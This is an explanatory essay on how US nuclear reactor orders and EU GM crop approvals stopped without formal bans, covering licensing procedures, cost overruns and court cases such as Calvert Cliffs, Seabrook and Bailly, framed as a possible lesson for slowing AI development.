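# How US reactor orders and European GM crop approvals stopped without a ban, and what this suggests about slowing AI

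## What a moratorium without a ban is, and how reactors and GM crops are approved

Nuclear power in the United States and genetically modified (GM) crops in the European Union stopped expanding for years, although no federal or EU law prohibited them. Between 1974 and the late 2000s, US utilities placed no reactor order that ended in a working plant. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. Meanwhile, existing reactors kept running, and European importers kept buying GM crops that the EU had already approved.

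No major government has banned advanced AI, so some people who want to slow its development study these cases to learn whether permits, power supply and lawsuits could slow it without a ban. Others study them as a warning that a useful technology can stall without anyone deciding that it should.

### The two gaps

A reactor order is a utility's contract with a manufacturer for a reactor, and the utility can cancel it later. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a yearbook from the statistics office of the US Department of Energy, lists 42 orders for 1973, more than for any other year. Utilities ordered 28 reactors in 1974 and a total of 13 over the next four years. From 1979 to 2003, where the yearbook's figures end, they ordered none. By then, buyers had cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors ever ordered in the country.

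| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Construction permits issued | Full-power operating licences issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 |

Sources differ on when US utilities stopped ordering reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Policy*, a 2014 briefing for members of Congress, dates the last order to 1978, but adds that utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the Department of Energy, dates the end of orders to 1975, which leaves out nine later orders that were all cancelled. The most important year for explaining why reactor building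 stopped is 1973, because the last orders that were not cancelled date from that year.

The European gap has clearer start and end dates. According to the American Society of International Law's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, the last approval before the halt came in October 1998. The next came on 19 May 2004, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, authorised sweet corn from Bt11, a GM maize made by the Swiss company Syngenta. The Commission's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004) mentions that the EU had allowed imports of Bt11 grain since 1998 and that European feed and food makers used it widely. CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported in *Commission give the green light to GM crop* that the new approval covered only imports and that an application to grow the crop in Europe was still pending.

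### De facto moratorium, ban, pause and collapse

A de facto moratorium is a halt in approvals or new projects that no law or formal decision has declared. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the halt in European GM crop approvals. The WTO panel that heard the dispute found a general de facto moratorium on approvals between June 1999 and August 2003 (WTO, 2006). According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the halt was "general" because it covered every application then pending, and "de facto" because the EU had never formally adopted it. The panel traced it to acts and omissions by five member states, the Commission, or both.

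The panel's starting date is later than October 1998 because the panel was dating a policy, while the longer count measures an absence of approvals. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would try to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Their announcement did not bind other governments. The EU categorically denied before the panel that any moratorium existed. It could do so because the halt was undeclared, and the complaining countries had to prove that the halt existed before they could argue about whether it was lawful.

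A ban written into law leaves no such doubt, because anyone can read it. California passed one in 1976, forbidding its energy commission to certify new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two utilities sued, and in 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law, accepting California's argument that its purpose was economic. No federal law banned reactors, and California's applied only within the state, so it can't by itself explain why orders stopped across the country.

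A declared pause is public too, and it usually has a stated condition for ending. In June 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the nuclear waste findings that reactor licences relied on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, suspended its final licensing decisions, and applicants knew throughout what would end the suspension. The NRC lifted it in August 2014, when it approved a new rule on waste storage, according to the Congressional Research Service.

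A market collapse is harder to tell apart from a de facto moratorium. If customers need less of a product, or a cheaper one displaces it, nobody applies for a permit, and the result looks the same in the statistics. The Congressional Research Service attributes the long halt in reactor orders to high capital costs, public concern about safety and waste, and the burden of complying with regulation, without ranking them. *Nuclear Power in the USA*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, puts more weight on the appeal of gas-fired plants and on frequent construction delays. These explanations overlap because "high cost" can have several causes. A reactor may be expensive because it is difficult to build, because regulators changed the requirements halfway through, or because a lawsuit added two years of interest. Only the first of these is purely a matter of the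 market.

The word "moratorium" therefore fits Europe better than the United States. In Europe, companies applied and the authorities did not decide. The WTO panel examined 27 products and found undue delay, meaning an unjustifiably long approval procedure, for 24 of them. In the United States, companies mostly stopped applying. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Domenici Lauds First Application to Build a Nuclear Power Plant in Decades* (2007) reports that two companies had just filed the first application for a new plant in 29 years, for a site in Texas. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* lists 18 applications between 2007 and 2009 and none in the decade before.

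Federal regulators kept licensing reactors after orders faded. Between 1975 and 1979 they issued 48 construction permits, while utilities placed 13 orders. From 1980 to 1996 they issued 51 full-power operating licences for plants ordered long before, and the number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990. Orders therefore did not stop simply because Washington refused to license reactors. The licensing system may still have contributed, because a utility that expected a slow and costly procedure had reason never to apply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, a brochure from the early 2000s, also mentions about 100 plants that began licensing and did not complete it.

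The two cases therefore need different explanations. The first has to explain why buyers gave up on reactors, and the second why officials and ministers left applications for GM crops unanswered.

### Who had to agree to a US reactor

Around 1970, a reactor needed the agreement of the utility that would own it, the federal nuclear regulator and the state utility commission.

The decision began with the utility's board, which was free to order a reactor, choose a coal plant or build nothing. The Supreme Court noted in 1983 that a new nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years of advance planning, so a board had to base its choice on a forecast of how much electricity its customers would want more than a decade later. Gillespie and colleagues found that about half of the utilities that invested in nuclear power bought a single reactor, and that most of the newcomers had never planned or run a plant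 so expensive or complex. Many boards changed their minds after ordering.

A reactor needed the federal regulator's approval twice. Until 1975 the regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress had also charged with promoting nuclear power. Gillespie and colleagues describe the AEC as in conflict with itself over the two tasks. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and others took over promotion.

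The first federal approval was the construction permit. The utility submitted a preliminary safety analysis and information about the site and the utility's finances. From 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act also required a review of the environmental effects. The agency's staff reviewed the application, as did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent committee of technical experts. A licensing board of one lawyer and two people with technical qualifications then held a public hearing, which the law required even if nobody objected. Residents, campaign groups or local governments could ask to join the case as full parties, called intervenors. A contested hearing is a trial-like proceeding on the objections that the board has admitted.

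Once it had the permit, the utility could start building from a preliminary design. During construction it finished the design and applied for the second approval, the operating licence. The staff and the expert committee reviewed the plant again, this time with the final safety analysis and the emergency plans. A second hearing took place only if someone with an interest in the case requested one.

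All the plants of the first boom needed one approval to build and another to operate. A utility had therefore spent most of a reactor's cost before it learned whether it would be allowed to run it, which put that money at risk. In 1989 the NRC created an alternative, the combined licence, a single approval to build a reactor and then operate it if it is built as specified.

The U.S. Supreme Court read the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as giving the federal government control over radiation safety, while states kept their older powers over whether a new plant was needed, what it might cost and what customers would pay. When state commissions set electricity prices, they also determined how much of a reactor's cost the utility could recover through its rate base, the investment on which it may earn a return, so a reactor that met every federal safety rule could still ruin its owner financially.

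Each of these bodies could stop a plant on its own grounds, but none could force a utility to build one. The Court observed that a favourable NRC decision did not oblige a utility to build. This is why the federal government's considerable enthusiasm for nuclear power in the early 1970s could not by itself produce orders.

### Who had to agree to a GM crop in the EU

A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in Europe in the 1990s followed the procedure in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), which remained in force until October 2002. The Council is where ministers of the member states adopt EU laws, and "European Communities" is an older name for the EU. An approval was valid in all member states, so all of them had a say in it.

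The company first sent a dossier with a risk assessment to the competent authority of the country where it meant to launch the product. That authority had 90 days to reject the application or pass it to the Commission with a favourable opinion, not counting time spent waiting for further information it had requested from the company. The Commission forwarded the dossier to the other member states. If none of them objected within 60 days, the first authority gave its written consent and the product could go on sale.

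If even one country objected and gave reasons, and the national authorities could not settle the matter among themselves in time, the decision moved to the Commission. The Commission then had to put a draft before a committee of member-state representatives, which voted by qualified majority, with larger countries having more votes. If the committee supported the draft, the Commission adopted it. If the committee rejected the draft or reached no majority either way, the Commission had to send a proposal to the Council, where ministers voted under the same rule. If the ministers had not acted after three months, the Commission was to adopt the measure itself.

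Even then, the authority that had first received the application gave the formal consent. In a French dispute, the EU's Court of Justice held that this authority had to issue the consent once the Commission had decided in favour, according to InforMEA's summary of the ruling.

A member state could restrict or ban an approved product on its own territory only provisionally, under the safeguard clause, and only if it had justifiable reasons to consider the product a risk to health or the environment. The state had to inform the Commission and the other governments at once, and the EU was to rule on the matter within three months.

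The directive set time limits for the national authorities and the Council, but none for the Commission to put a draft before the committee. An application could therefore sit with the Commission without anyone refusing it, even though the written procedure led every application to an answer.

Bt11 sweet corn went through a closely related procedure for novel foods. *Proposed Council Decision authorising the placing on the market of sweet corn* (2004), a Commission memorandum reprinted in Times Higher Education, gives the dates. Novartis, whose seed business later became part of Syngenta, applied to the Dutch authorities on 11 February 1999. The Dutch authorities concluded that the corn was as safe as ordinary sweet corn. Other member states objected, so the Commission asked the EU's Scientific Committee on Food, which agreed with the Dutch on 17 April 2002. The committee of member states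 voted almost twenty months later, on 8 December 2003. Six countries voted in favour, six voted against and three abstained, so there was no qualified majority, and the Commission sent its proposal to the Council in January 2004. The authorisation followed in May, more than five years after the application.

Much of that time was spent on whether the corn was safe. France's food safety agency raised concerns in 2000, in 2001 and again in November 2003. The Commission maintained that the last opinion contained nothing scientifically new and that the EU's scientists had already dealt with the earlier ones. But the Commission was defending its own proposal, and France held that the assessment had left scientific questions open. While a US utility faced separate bodies for safety, need and price, a seed company in Europe had to persuade one body after another that the same product was safe. Governments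 that the scientists had failed to convince could raise the same doubts again when they voted.

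## The boom in US reactor orders and its first overruns, 1963–1973

In the early 1960s US utilities had little commercial reason to buy reactors. The AEC had helped them build small demonstration plants, which worked but produced more expensive electricity than coal plants. Larger reactors were expected to cost less per kilowatt of capacity, but no utility wanted to risk its own money on the first one. In 1962 Congress's atomic energy committee earmarked $20 million to subsidise commercial-size plants, and the manufacturer Westinghouse contracted to build two. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) puts their price at about $180 per kilowatt after the subsidy, compared with $110 to $160 for a coal plant at the time.

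### Oyster Creek and the fixed-price plants

In December 1963 Westinghouse's main rival, General Electric (GE), agreed to build a reactor at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million and with no federal subsidy. That is about $102 per kilowatt at the 650-megawatt capacity given in *Nuclear Power*, a history of the industry in the magazine Invention & Technology. Montgomery and Quirk give $132. Part of the difference probably comes from which capacity is used, since GE guaranteed only 540 megawatts but designed the plant for 670, according to *Construction of Oyster Creek Nuclear Reactor*. Even at the higher price, cheap nuclear fuel gave the reactor an advantage over coal at that site. It was the first reactor that a US utility chose on cost alone.

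The industry called such a contract "turnkey". The manufacturer designed and built the whole plant, took it through licensing and handed it over ready to run, at a fixed price that excluded only interest during construction. Westinghouse matched GE's offer. By June 1966, when GE stopped selling on these terms, utilities had bought 13 plants this way, or 14 counting one whose contract capped the price without fixing it.

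Both manufacturers lost heavily. A 1974 study for the AEC estimated that the 13 plants had cost them $2.33 billion to build, while the utilities reported costs of $1.25 billion. Montgomery and Quirk treat the implied loss of about $1.08 billion as an educated guess, though executives at the two companies suggested a similar sum in letters.

Historians usually describe these plants as loss leaders. Pope, in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, writes that the companies knew they would make no profit and hoped to stimulate later sales. In one version, GE expected to lose money on Oyster Creek and break even after three such plants, because its engineers would learn to build each one more cheaply. Montgomery and Quirk doubt that either company foresaw how large the losses would be. Both views could be right, since GE may have planned for a small loss and suffered a very large one. In that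 case, the Oyster Creek price misled GE as well as the buyers. Westinghouse blamed its overruns partly on labour costs, which had been rising by about 5% a year but rose by about 30% a year from 1967. The fixed-price offers had ended by 1967.

### The rush of orders

Other utilities held back at first, and some asked for reactor bids only to bargain with their coal suppliers. They ordered no reactors in 1964 and seven in 1965. Then they ordered 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, most of them after GE had withdrawn its fixed price. Gillespie and colleagues count 44 orders on cost-plus terms in the year and a half after the turnkey offers ended. Under those terms, the buyer pays the plant's actual cost plus the builder's fee.

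Montgomery and Quirk compiled the orders and the utilities' own cost estimates, in dollars of the day:

| Year of order | Reactors ordered | First estimate ($ per kW) | Estimate in April 1976 ($ per kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 4 | – | – |
| 1964 | 0 | – | – |
| 1965 | 7 | 123 | – |
| 1966 | 21 | 122 | 429 |
| 1967 | 31 | 148 | 539 |
| 1968 | 16 | 156 | 578 |
| 1969 | 8 | 208 | 701 |
| 1970 | 15 | 217 | 501 |
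| 1971 | 21 | 301 | 591 |
| 1972 | 38 | 420 | 722 |
| 1973 | 37 | 583 | 678 |

The estimates for 1965 and 1966 exclude the fixed-price plants, and the first figure for 1973 dates from January 1975. The last column covers only plants still unfinished in 1976, so it excludes those completed fastest. Orders peaked in 1972 in Montgomery and Quirk's count, by a margin of one order, and in 1973 in the Energy Information Administration's.

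Utilities had several reasons to order reactors without a guaranteed price. Demand for electricity was growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double every ten years. Coal suppliers stopped cutting their prices in 1965, and utilities expected clean-air rules to make coal plants more expensive. A reactor also added more to a utility's rate base than a coal plant did, which raised the profit that state commissions allowed.

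The free-market think tank AIER (2026) calls rate-base treatment a de facto insurance policy for utilities that committed to an experimental technology. Montgomery and Quirk similarly argue that a manufacturer offering fixed prices permanently would have had to charge extra for the risk of overruns, while a regulated monopoly could pass overruns on to its customers. Utilities therefore had reason to prefer cost-plus contracts, as long as state commissions kept approving the bills.

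### Why buyers could not see the true costs

In 1967, utilities had little besides the turnkey prices to help them estimate the cost of a large reactor. Those prices excluded the overruns, which GE and Westinghouse absorbed and seldom discussed. Gillespie and colleagues found that US utilities had ordered about 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, equivalent to 70 reactors of 1,000 megawatts, by the time the first full-scale plants came into service. About 45 utilities had ordered or built reactors before Oyster Creek began commercial operation in late 1969.

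The first completed plants also made reactors look cheaper than they were. Many of those that started up in 1970 and 1971 were turnkey plants, so the average cost that utilities reported in those years was only about $125 per kilowatt. The two subsidised Westinghouse plants had also been finished on time and apparently under budget. The higher costs became clear in 1975, after the boom had ended, when newly completed plants averaged $425 per kilowatt.

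There were warnings about reactor prices. GE admitted in its annual report in 1967 that commitments it had made earlier to win customers were still affecting its earnings. The president of the National Coal Association publicly drew the obvious conclusion, but he represented a competing fuel.

Official cost estimates wrongly reassured buyers. A study for the AEC, based on March 1967 prices, estimated that a 1,000-megawatt plant would cost about $135 per kilowatt. It assumed no inflation and an unrealistically low interest rate, and it left out some of the materials. The AEC's next estimates were $250 in June 1969 and $350 in January 1971.

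The AEC also published a report on the industry almost every year. Davis (2018), in *New Reports?*, found no mention of construction delays or overruns in the volumes for 1964 to 1968. The volume for 1969 reported that 11 of the 13 plants due that year or the next were running 2 to 13 months late. Costs had risen by 25% to 30%.

### Reactors grew faster than experience

Utilities had cut the cost of coal power for decades by building larger plants, and they expected larger reactors to do the same for nuclear power. Typical orders grew from 500 to 800 megawatts while the largest US reactor in service produced 200. By the time the 436-megawatt San Onofre plant in California reached full power in December 1967, utilities had ordered units of nearly 1,100 megawatts.

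The difference in size mattered for safety. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive. The core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor contains enough of this material to melt if the cooling fails, so designers added emergency systems that would keep pumping in water. Nobody had fully tested these systems. The AEC declared them its top safety priority in 1966, but in 1969 it had only three people evaluating the designs for new reactors, according to Invention & Technology. In 1971, calculations suggested that steam from an overheated core might keep the emergency water from reaching its hottest part.

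Utilities were thus committing themselves to plants with unfinished designs, as they had from the start. The AEC's *Opinion and Order* on Oyster Creek records that the licensing board issued a provisional construction permit but would not yet conclude that the reactor could run at its proposed power, because some design features were not available for analysis. When a safety question came up later, builders had to alter plants already under construction. Individual changes could be cheap. Montgomery and Quirk cite a 1971 review of emergency cooling that added about $4 million to a typical reactor, little more than 1% of its cost at the time, but also delayed five plants.

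Larger reactors also took longer to build, and a later statistical study by the Energy Information Administration found that the extra time added more to costs than the larger size saved.

### How time becomes money

The overnight cost of a plant is what it would cost if built at once, without interest or price rises during construction. A real utility borrows for years before it can sell any electricity from the plant. Suppose it spends an overnight cost C evenly over T years and pays interest at an annual rate r, compounded continuously. A dollar spent at time t carries interest for the remaining T − t years and grows to e^(r(T − t)) dollars. Adding up all the spending from start to finish gives:

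Total cost = C × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

For a plant that takes 6 years to build at 8% interest, rT is 0.48 and the multiplier is about 1.28, so interest adds about 28% to the overnight cost. For 12 years at 12%, rT is 1.44 and the multiplier is about 2.24, so interest exceeds the overnight cost. These rates are illustrative. The safest US companies paid about 5.5% on their bonds in 1967 and 7.4% in 1973, and rates were far higher around 1980.

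| Construction time | 8% interest | 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| 12 years | 1.68 | 2.24 |

Delays and high interest rates compound each other. From a starting value of 1.28, doubling the construction time adds 0.40 to the multiplier and the higher interest rate adds 0.18, but the two together add 0.96.

The timing of a delay also matters. When a finished plant waits a year for its operating licence, interest accrues on everything the utility has spent. At a 12% rate, that year adds nearly 13% to the total. A year lost before construction begins adds much less interest, since the utility has spent little by then.

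Inflation raises the cost further, because wages and materials become more expensive each year. If prices rise by 8% a year during the 12-year project at 12%, the multiplier goes from 2.24 to about 3.35. Some of that increase reflects only the dollar's falling value, and customers would also pay in less valuable dollars. But the utility had to raise the money before then, and its original budget was now useless.

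For reactors ordered in 1974, at the end of the boom, interest and inflation already made up nearly half of the average total cost of $730 million, according to Invention & Technology. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that each month's delay in getting a construction permit cost $8.9 million. It found that the time from planning to completion had grown from 6 or 7 years to 10 or 11 in about a decade.

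### The AEC's own explanations

The AEC's explanation for the overruns changed. In its report for 1969, it mainly blamed the builders' inexperience with nuclear plants and a shortage of skilled workers. For 1970, according to Davis's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 2* (2018), it blamed the industry's rapid growth, which had outrun the supply of components, engineers and craftsmen. It expected the trouble to pass as firms gained experience. The price of the reactor system had stayed fairly steady, and its share of total plant cost fell from 25% to 17% in three years as the rest of the plant became more expensive.

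The list for 1971 included backfits, meaning changes that the regulator requires to a plant already built or under construction. Davis (2018), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*, connects them to designs that were frozen while the rules were not. The AEC's list for 1973, which Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, quotes in full, named eight causes:

- changes in regulatory procedures
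- delays in licensing
- late delivery of equipment
- price rises during the resulting delays
- a shortage of skilled labour
- falling productivity on building sites
- general inflation in equipment, materials and wages
- additional work to meet new environmental, safety and other standards

The AEC did not say how much each cause contributed, but it said that many of them had also raised the cost of other power plants. It estimated that a reactor took an average of 7.5 years to build and a comparable coal or oil plant about 6. At 8% interest, the extra year and a half would raise a plant's cost by only about 7%, so the longer construction time alone cannot explain much of the overrun.

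A trade magazine's survey in March 1970 broadly supports the AEC's list of causes of delay. It found labour trouble at 28 delayed plants, licensing delays at 25, late reactor vessels at 21 and public opposition at 16, with some plants having more than one of these problems. Outside evidence is useful here because the AEC both promoted and licensed reactors, so it might have played down its own part in the delays.

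Opponents caused only part of the licensing backlog. Montgomery and Quirk calculated that construction permits took an average of 8.7 months for uncontested applications filed in 1966 and 28.3 months for those filed in 1970, though the second average covers only three applications. Reviews took longer because the AEC's staff had far more reactors to assess, in a growing variety of designs.

Montgomery and Quirk conclude that such bottlenecks explain most of the cost increases up to 1970. For the years after that, they give more weight to new safety and environmental requirements, many of which they trace to intervenors. The 1974 study for the AEC attributed about $90 per kilowatt, roughly 15% of the average cost estimate for a reactor ordered in 1973, to design changes that regulators had required between 1971 and 1973. This figure excludes the interest and inflation that accumulated while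 engineers redesigned the plants.

By 1971 utilities knew that reactors were becoming more expensive, but they still ordered more of them each year until 1972 or 1973. Many thought the delays were temporary and came from too many orders at once. In 1970 the head of Westinghouse's power business predicted that plants would again take five years once the industry had worked through the orders of 1966 and 1967. Coal was also risky, because mine-safety rules had raised its price and utilities did not know what pollution controls would cost. A few utilities, including Florida's largest, still switched from planned reactors back to coal in 1972. At the end of 1973 the AEC counted 199 reactors that were operable, under construction or on order. Only 36 of them were in commercial operation, and utilities could still cancel many of the others.

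## Court rulings and contested hearings, 1971–1983

Most of the reactors on the AEC's list still needed at least one federal approval, and opponents could contest each one. Section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act gave them the right to a hearing on amendments as well as new licences, so a utility that wanted to change its permit could face another hearing.

### How a contested case worked

A case began when the agency published a notice of the application. Opponents then usually had about 30 days to petition to intervene. They had to show standing, meaning that the reactor could affect them personally, and living near the site was normally enough. They also had to raise at least one contention, a specific objection with a stated basis. Licensing boards rejected contentions that were vague or that attacked the agency's general rules.

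The parties then exchanged documents, answered written questions and took sworn statements from each other's witnesses. At the hearing, lawyers cross-examined the witnesses, and the utility had to prove that its plant met the requirements. The losing side could appeal the licensing board's decision to an appeal board inside the agency, and then to a federal court of appeals. Christensen's *Citizens for Safe Power, Inc., and Audubon Naturalist Council* records that opponents of Maine Yankee took their case to the federal court, but by then the utility had built the reactor.

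Intervenors had to pay their own lawyers and experts. In 1982 a Chicago law centre asked the NRC to reimburse its work on two proceedings about the planned Bailly reactor in Indiana. Malsch (1982) passed the claim to the commissioners in *Request for Fees and Expenses Under the Equal Access to Justice Act*. The claim covered about 3,330 hours of two lawyers' time, worth $250,000 at the highest rate the law allowed. One proceeding had opened in November 1979, and the lawyers were still preparing to question witnesses in July 1981.

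In August 1980, a licensing board refused to let the City of Gary, a steelworkers' union branch and three campaign groups intervene in one of the Bailly proceedings, according to the city's *Brief in Support of Appeal from Order Denying Petition to Intervene*.

### Calvert Cliffs and the licensing pause

The National Environmental Policy Act took effect on 1 January 1970. It required federal agencies to write a detailed statement on the environmental effects of their major decisions and to consider alternatives. Until then the AEC had regulated only radiation. It maintained, and the courts agreed, that it had no authority over other hazards, such as the warm water that reactors discharged into rivers.

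The AEC adopted its final rules under the new law in December 1970. Opponents of two reactors under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Maryland's Chesapeake Bay, joined the Sierra Club and other national groups in challenging the rules in court. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) sets out the four disputed points and the court's answers.

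| The AEC's rule | What the court required |
|---|---|
| Licensing boards would consider effects other than radiation only if a party or the staff raised them | Boards had to consider them in every case that came before them |
| Nobody could raise these effects in a hearing announced before 4 March 1971 | The AEC could not wait 14 months to apply the law |
| A certificate from another agency would settle whether a plant met that agency's standards | The AEC had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental costs itself |
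| Plants already under construction would face no changes or halts on these grounds until the operating licence | The AEC had to review them during construction and consider halting work |

In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ordered the AEC to revise all four rules. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC had argued that the country faced power shortages and that longer reviews would delay needed plants. Wright replied that a power crisis, even if real, did not excuse the agency from considering the environment.

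The court's reasoning was weakest on water pollution. Two senators who had negotiated the relevant clause had told the Senate that, with a state certificate, the licensing agency would not need to prepare a detailed statement on water quality. The court gave their remarks little weight. The Environmental Law Reporter described the AEC's reading of the clause as reasonable too.

The AEC decided in August 1971 not to appeal. It published new rules within six weeks of the judgment, according to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992). Utilities now had to weigh a plant's environmental harm against its benefits and estimate the consequences of possible accidents, except the very worst, which the AEC thought too unlikely to consider. The AEC's staff had to make their own assessment. Companies that already held permits had to explain why they should not stop work during the review.

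The ruling affected 60 cases involving 83 reactors. The AEC's director of regulation hoped to limit the delay to six months if he could hire 60 more specialists, while others expected licensing to stop for up to a year. Some later accounts describe an 18-month halt, but the Energy Information Administration counts eight construction permits and six full-power licences for 1972, so licensing must have resumed sooner. The AEC also allowed some utilities to prepare and excavate sites before they had a permit (Lynch, Hulman and Bykoski, 1981, *NRC Staff Evaluation of the Bailly Construction Permit Extension Request*).

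Even a short pause was expensive for plants that were nearly finished. An executive of Consolidated Edison, New York's utility, complained that a delay at its Indian Point 2 reactor would force the company to run older plants that polluted far more. Walker blames the AEC for much of the disruption. He thinks the agency would have caused less delay if it had accepted the new law as readily as the Army Corps of Engineers, which also promoted construction.

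Reactor orders peaked over the next two years despite the pause. The environmental review at Calvert Cliffs found no major harm, and the first reactor there received its operating licence in 1974. The judgment had changed what the agency had to examine before issuing a licence, but it had not taken away the agency's power to issue one.

### The core-cooling hearings

Late in 1970 and early in 1971, researchers working for the AEC in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model of a reactor core. They let the cooling water escape through a break and pumped in emergency water, but about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the calculations engineers used to show that emergency cooling systems would work. They did not prove that the systems would fail, because the model was only nine inches long, compared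 with 12 feet for a real core, and differed from a power reactor in other ways.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962*, whose later chapters go past 1962, describes how the AEC tried to settle the emergency cooling issue quietly, withholding the results even from Congress's atomic energy committee. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety criteria that forced some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded two years earlier to oppose the misuse of technology, attacked the criteria as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. One licensing board announced that it did not know enough about emergency cooling to approve new applications, and intervenors elsewhere began to raise the same objection.

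The AEC responded by moving the dispute from individual cases to one national hearing, whose outcome would apply to every reactor. The hearing began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages, and the testimony exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts. The final rule kept most of the interim criteria but tightened some. For example, it lowered the temperature limit for the metal tubes around the fuel during an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

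Both sides gained from the change of forum. Intervenors got a stricter standard for the whole industry, which no single licensing case could have given them, and the agency got a rule that opponents could not challenge again at each plant.

### Seabrook

Public Service Company of New Hampshire applied in 1973 to build two reactors at Seabrook, beside a salt marsh on the state's coast. Local and regional environmental groups intervened. In June 1976 the licensing board approved the construction permits by two votes to one.

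The main dispute was over cooling. The company planned to draw seawater through long tunnels under the seabed and return it to the ocean much warmer. Opponents argued that this would kill fish and clam larvae. Under federal water law, the company could avoid cooling towers only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed that marine life would be adequately protected. Seabrook therefore depended on a second federal agency, which had no duty to promote or license reactors.

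The EPA's regional office rejected the tunnels in November 1976, after the company had started construction. Early in 1977 the NRC's appeal board suspended the permits. The head of the EPA overruled the regional office that June, and work resumed in the summer. In February 1978 a federal appeals court set his approval aside because he had relied on expert findings that opponents had not had a proper chance to contest. The NRC stopped construction again in July. The EPA approved the same system again in August, and work resumed.

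Meanwhile the Clamshell Alliance, a coalition of New England activists, used civil disobedience against the Seabrook plant. Police arrested 18 of its members at the site on 1 August 1976, and three weeks later they arrested about 180. The following spring some 2,000 people occupied the site, and police arrested 1,414 of them. The state held many in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks. The occupations delayed construction less than the cooling dispute did, but they made Seabrook known across the country.

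The opponents never persuaded the NRC to refuse a licence. The company built the tunnels, cancelled the second reactor in 1984 and finished the first in 1986. That reactor received its full-power licence only in March 1990, after a dispute over evacuation plans and its main owner's bankruptcy. This delay cost far more in interest than the stops of 1977 and 1978, because the reactor was already finished.

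### Bailly

Bailly's opponents did see the reactor abandoned. Northern Indiana Public Service Company wanted to build it on Lake Michigan, next to the Indiana Dunes National Lakeshore. The AEC issued the construction permit in May 1974. Five months later, a federal appeals court halted construction while it considered the opponents' case.

In April 1975 that court found that the AEC had broken its own rule on the distance between reactors and towns, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Porter County Chapter of the Izaak Walton League of Am. v. Atomic* (1975). It held that the site was too close to the city limits of Portage, which was expected to grow beyond 25,000 residents. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision that November, holding that the AEC could measure from where people actually lived. The appeals court upheld the permit in April 1976. By then the company had lost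 18 months of construction, and it waited seven more months until the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

It then had problems with the foundations. The company had said under oath that it would drive the piles under the main buildings down to bedrock or to a compact layer of glacial soil. In 1977 it proposed loosening the ground with jets of water first, which the NRC's staff rejected because the jets might weaken the soil. In 1978 it proposed shorter piles that would stop in a higher layer. In the NRC staff's evaluation, Lynch and colleagues counted 50 months of excusable delay up to September 1979, when the company had originally expected to finish.

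| Cause of delay at Bailly | Months |
|---|---|
| Long hearings before the permit | 4 |
| Court order to stop construction | 18 |
| Bringing contractors back after the court case | 2 |
| Underground wall to protect groundwater in the national park | 2 |
| Proposals, tests and reviews of the piles | 18 |
| NRC reorganisation after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 | 6 |
| **Total** | **50** |

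Hearings and litigation account for about half of these months, including the time needed to bring contractors back. Most of the rest came from a technical problem the company created by changing its design. NRC staff then took until March 1981 to accept the shorter piles, mainly for internal reasons unrelated to any serious defect in the proposal.

The opponents had asked for a hearing on the piles, and the NRC had refused, arguing that the permit had left their length open. In *People of the State of Illinois v. NRC* (1981), the D.C. Circuit appeals court disagreed, reasoning that the public could fairly have understood the permit to settle the length. It ordered the NRC to add the piles to a pending hearing on the completion date. The judges did not expect this to cause much delay. On 20 August the NRC prohibited pile driving until the hearing was over, and the company cancelled the plant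 within days.

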